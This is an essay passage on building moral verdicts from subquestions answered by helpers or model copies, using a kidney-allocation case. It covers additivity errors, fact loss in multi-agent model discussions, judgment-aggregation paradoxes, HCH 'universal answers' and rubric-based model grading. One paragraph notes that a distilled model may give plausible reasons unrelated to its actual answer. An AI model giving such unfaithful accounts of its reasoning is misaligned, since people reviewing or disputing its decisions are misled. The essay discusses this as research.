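Construction doesn't need a formula for the final weighing, however. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that some considerations, such as gratitude, always count, but that no useful rule settles every conflict between them. If he was right, helpers can say which considerations count and Alice can weigh them by judgment. Holism is mainly a problem for helpers who answer without the context, and Alice can reduce that problem by telling them more about the case.

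### When adding goes wrong

Another mistake is to assume that each consideration adds the same amount wherever it occurs. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, traced this assumption to a common kind of argument. According to *The Significance of Value Additivity*, he called these "contrast arguments". James Rachels, for example, described one man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance and another who watches his cousin drown for the same reason. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But this follows only if the difference has the same effect in every case.

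A tree of subquestions invites the same mistake. Suppose Alice thinks that waiting strengthens a patient's claim to whatever the transplant would give them. She would score each patient by

years gained × (1 + 0.2 × years waited).

The younger patient gets 20 × 1.2 = 24 points and the older gets 10 × 1.8 = 18, so the younger wins by 6.

Suppose Alice leaves the considerations to two helpers who share her view. One compares patients who have each waited a year and reports that gaining 20 years instead of 10 is worth 12 points. The other compares patients who would each gain 30 years and reports that waiting four years instead of one is worth 18 points. If Alice subtracts the first figure from the second, the older patient wins by 6 points. Both reports are correct, but the answer is wrong by Alice's own standard. If the second helper had compared patients who would each gain 10 years, as the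 older patient would, the longer wait would have been worth only 6 points, and the younger patient would have correctly won by 6.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested how closely language models' judgments of a person match the sum of their judgments of that person's acts. The researchers had models judge single acts and people described by two acts, then converted the judgments into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73 per cent of the variation in the people's ratings. The more extreme act got extra weight, equivalent to about 35 points. On the usual Elo scale, that would raise a player's chance of winning an even match from 50 to 55 per cent.

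Adding was therefore a fair approximation for these models. But different models tended to depart from the sum on the same people, so averaging several models wouldn't remove the error. The study measured models' judgments, and humans may combine acts differently.

### What helpers never see

Some of what Alice would learn in five days may not fit into a short answer. The philosopher John McDowell compares moral judgment to perception, in that a person with the right experience sees what a situation calls for without working it out from general principles. If he is right, the helper who looks up survival figures and the helper who thinks about queues both miss something because neither has met the patients. Alice then reads "three more years of dialysis" in a table. On a common schedule of three four-hour sessions a week, that is nearly 1,900 hours attached to a machine. Sitting through one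 session with the older patient might change how she weighs those years.

Feelings can also mislead Alice. If she spends an afternoon with the older patient and never meets the younger one, she may sympathize more with the older one just because they met. Working from separate reports protects her from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a general reply to McDowell, that people can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules. Moral perception might follow rules too. That doesn't help Alice much if nobody can state them, and many fluent speakers can't explain why a sentence is wrong.

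A sensible compromise is for helpers to find the facts and for the person who weighs them to meet both patients, or at least read both records in full. Only that person then has to spend the extra time.

Details also disappear when models talk to each other. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 710 moral disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,044 questions from news stories. They split the facts of each case among several copies of a model, assigned each copy a starting side and had them discuss the case for three rounds. They counted a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgment. By the end, between 22 and 72 per cent of the critical facts had disappeared from the whole group's messages, depending on the model, the type of case and which copies could talk to each other.

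Most of the loss came from the discussion. On the news questions, GPT‑4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of the critical facts when they talked to each other and 19 per cent when they didn't. The facts that survived were more general than the ones that were lost. Arranging the agents in a tree didn't reduce the loss on the moral disputes. Two of the three models lost about as many critical facts as when every agent could talk to every other, and GPT‑4.1 lost more.

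Wan and colleagues then chose clear-cut moral disputes that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussing them, a group of agents got 19 per cent wrong. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the group could not have done better than a model that was right every time. The agents were also holding a discussion, whereas Alice asks for particular facts. Still, she would be wise to keep the original records attached to the tree, to check whether an answer such as "four years on the list" leaves out "and turned down two kidneys".

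### Three judges and two premises

If several people answer each subquestion, the hospital has to decide whether to count votes on each subquestion or only on the final answer. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a case from legal scholarship in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts only the first condition, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. Each condition gets a majority of two to one, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable.

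List and Pettit write about courts, committees and political parties, not trees of subquestions, but the same thing can happen in the kidney case. Suppose three people agree that the younger patient should get the kidney only if the answer to both questions below is yes.

| | Would the younger patient gain far more years? | Could such a gain outweigh three more years of waiting? | Should the younger patient get the kidney? |
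|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | No |
| Bob | No | Yes | No |
| Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three people at the hospital vote on the parts and combine the results, the younger patient gets the kidney, but if they vote on the whole question, the older patient gets it. The results differ even though all three people are consistent and nobody miscounted.

Such disagreement needn't be rare. If each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each premise, the two methods disagree about 12 per cent of the time. More premises can make the conflict worse. With ten premises and the same chances, a large panel would almost certainly accept every premise, although fewer than 1 per cent of its members would accept all ten.

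List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Roughly, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual views, count each person equally, treat every question alike and always give the group consistent answers. A group has to give up one of these conditions, for instance by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from the results.

Bob's objection in this example is about a fact. If better survival figures convince him that the younger patient would gain far more years, he will reach Carol's conclusion from his own values, and the vote on the whole question will become two to one for the younger patient. So the hospital should settle the factual questions first and then let each person combine the facts with their own values. This doesn't work when both disputed questions are about values, because there may be no evidence that would change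 anyone's mind.

The combined result can even contradict every member's own conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase, yet every condition passes by two votes to one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a related failure. Many methods of combining moral evaluations without considering the context of each one can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if all its members do.

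Using copies of Alice doesn't necessarily avoid this. If she would choose the younger patient in only 60 per cent of her deliberations, her copies may disagree just as Alice, Bob and Carol do. Voting on every step was an efficient way to remove random mistakes from a long chain of reasoning, but on questions of value it can produce a combination of answers that hardly any copy of Alice would accept.

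### An answer that every copy repeats

A tree of copies may also agree too easily, as with the "universal answer" that persuades every copy in HCH to repeat it. Christiano raised the same worry about his oracle J. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, partly because the copies can answer some questions directly and would have no reason to give bizarre replies to those. He also hoped that copies could examine their reasoning closely enough to catch such an answer. If they couldn't, he would restrict them to well-founded questions, which always lead to simpler questions until the chain ends.

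Both remedies work well in chess. Alice can follow the moves to see whether they end in checkmate, and she can limit how many moves ahead she asks about.

In the kidney case, the answer that the copies repeat could sound reasonable. Suppose every copy says that past waiting can't be undone and therefore doesn't matter. Each copy consults another, finds the argument neat and passes it on. The condition J = R[J] holds, so by that definition this is Alice's considered judgment. But the condition would also hold if every copy said that a place in a queue is a promise, so it can't decide between the two answers.

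Alice can still test the argument. She might notice that last month's work can't be undone either, yet an employer still owes wages for it, so being in the past can't be enough to make something irrelevant. She can also check whether the argument relies on a false claim, and whether she would accept it if it favoured the other patient. These checks would remove many bad arguments, but they may not decide between two views that both pass, because careful people can resolve the same conflict between a principle and a case in different ways.

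Well-founded questions help less on values than in chess, because "How much should waiting count?" doesn't get closer to an obvious answer each time a copy passes it down. The copy at the bottom has no helpers, so it has to give an opinion, and the rest of the tree builds on that opinion.

Alice could compare copies who have heard the argument with copies who haven't. If only the first group accepts the conclusion, the argument is having an effect. But a good argument that nobody has thought of would have the same effect. Alice can use the comparison to choose which arguments to examine more closely, and she then has to judge them by standards she already accepts.

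### Reasons that a patient can dispute

Construction has a clear advantage over prediction on questions like this because the person who loses can see how the hospital reached its decision and object to a particular step.

Suppose Alice decides that a year of waiting is worth three years of life. The older patient has waited three years longer, which counts as nine years of life. That is less than the ten extra years the younger patient would gain, so the younger patient gets the kidney. The hospital shows the older patient this reasoning, and he points out that he joined the list at another hospital a year earlier than the record says. That makes his wait four years longer, which counts as twelve years of life, so he gets the kidney instead. If the hospital had only a predicted verdict, he might never have learned that the date mattered.

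He could also challenge the values. He might argue that three years of life is too little for a year on dialysis, or that nobody should trade the two at a fixed rate. The hospital doesn't have to agree, but it has to answer his specific objection. In Seattle, a published tree would have included a row for patient income, and critics could have objected to it before the committee used it.

Researchers who use language models to grade answers make a similar case for separate criteria. Malaquias et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that a single overall score hides the reasoning behind it and that a verdict on one criterion is simpler to get. *ExecRubrics* (2026) also says that people can inspect individual criteria, but adds that a model still has to interpret each one and that the usual weighted sum assumes the criteria don't affect one another.

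The visible reasons must also be the ones that produced the answer. If the hospital asks a distilled model for reasons afterwards, the model may give plausible ones that had nothing to do with its answer. For a decision that someone may dispute, the hospital should therefore run the slow process and keep the result.

### Criteria and whole judgments

Recent experiments have split moral evaluation into far more parts than Alice's six. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each criterion was supposed to cover one point and not overlap with any other, and another expert reviewed each list of criteria. A typical criterion is whether the answer mentions a particular consideration or explains how two considerations interact.

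The scores depended heavily on how the experts had worded the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, examined the 500 public dilemmas and found that many criteria combined several demands or required one particular line of argument. They had models rewrite 44 per cent of the criteria to meet the benchmark's own instructions. The average score for the same answers from 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

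Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria themselves. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 per cent of what the experts' lists contained, while its ordinary answers covered 71 per cent. For the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B, the figures were 86 and 54 per cent. This suggests that even small models can help Alice find considerations she has missed, which is encouraging for construction. But Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method doesn't test whether a model's final recommendation follows from its own weighing. A model could get full marks for mentioning years of life, waiting time and fairness, even if it recommended a different patient from the one its own weighing favoured.

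Outside ethics, splitting a judgment into parts has not reliably brought model graders closer to people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared overall scores with scores on separate criteria, on essay grading and instruction following. Scoring the criteria separately didn't consistently improve agreement with human graders, and the result depended on how the scores were combined. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer criteria made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. If a hospital used five models to check each row of the tree, the models could therefore increasingly agree with each other without getting closer to what Alice thinks.

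None of these experiments compared a moral verdict built from parts with the verdict of people who had spent hours on the whole case. The hospital could make that comparison by randomly assigning people to one of the two methods. With 20 people in each group, it could distinguish only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more from chance. It would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap. At five hours per person, that is about 3,800 hours of work in total.

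A gap would not show which group judged better, but the hospital could show the trees to the people who considered the whole case and ask which row they would change. If most of them add a row, the trees left something out. If they accept every row and still reject the conclusion, the problem is in how the rows were weighed.
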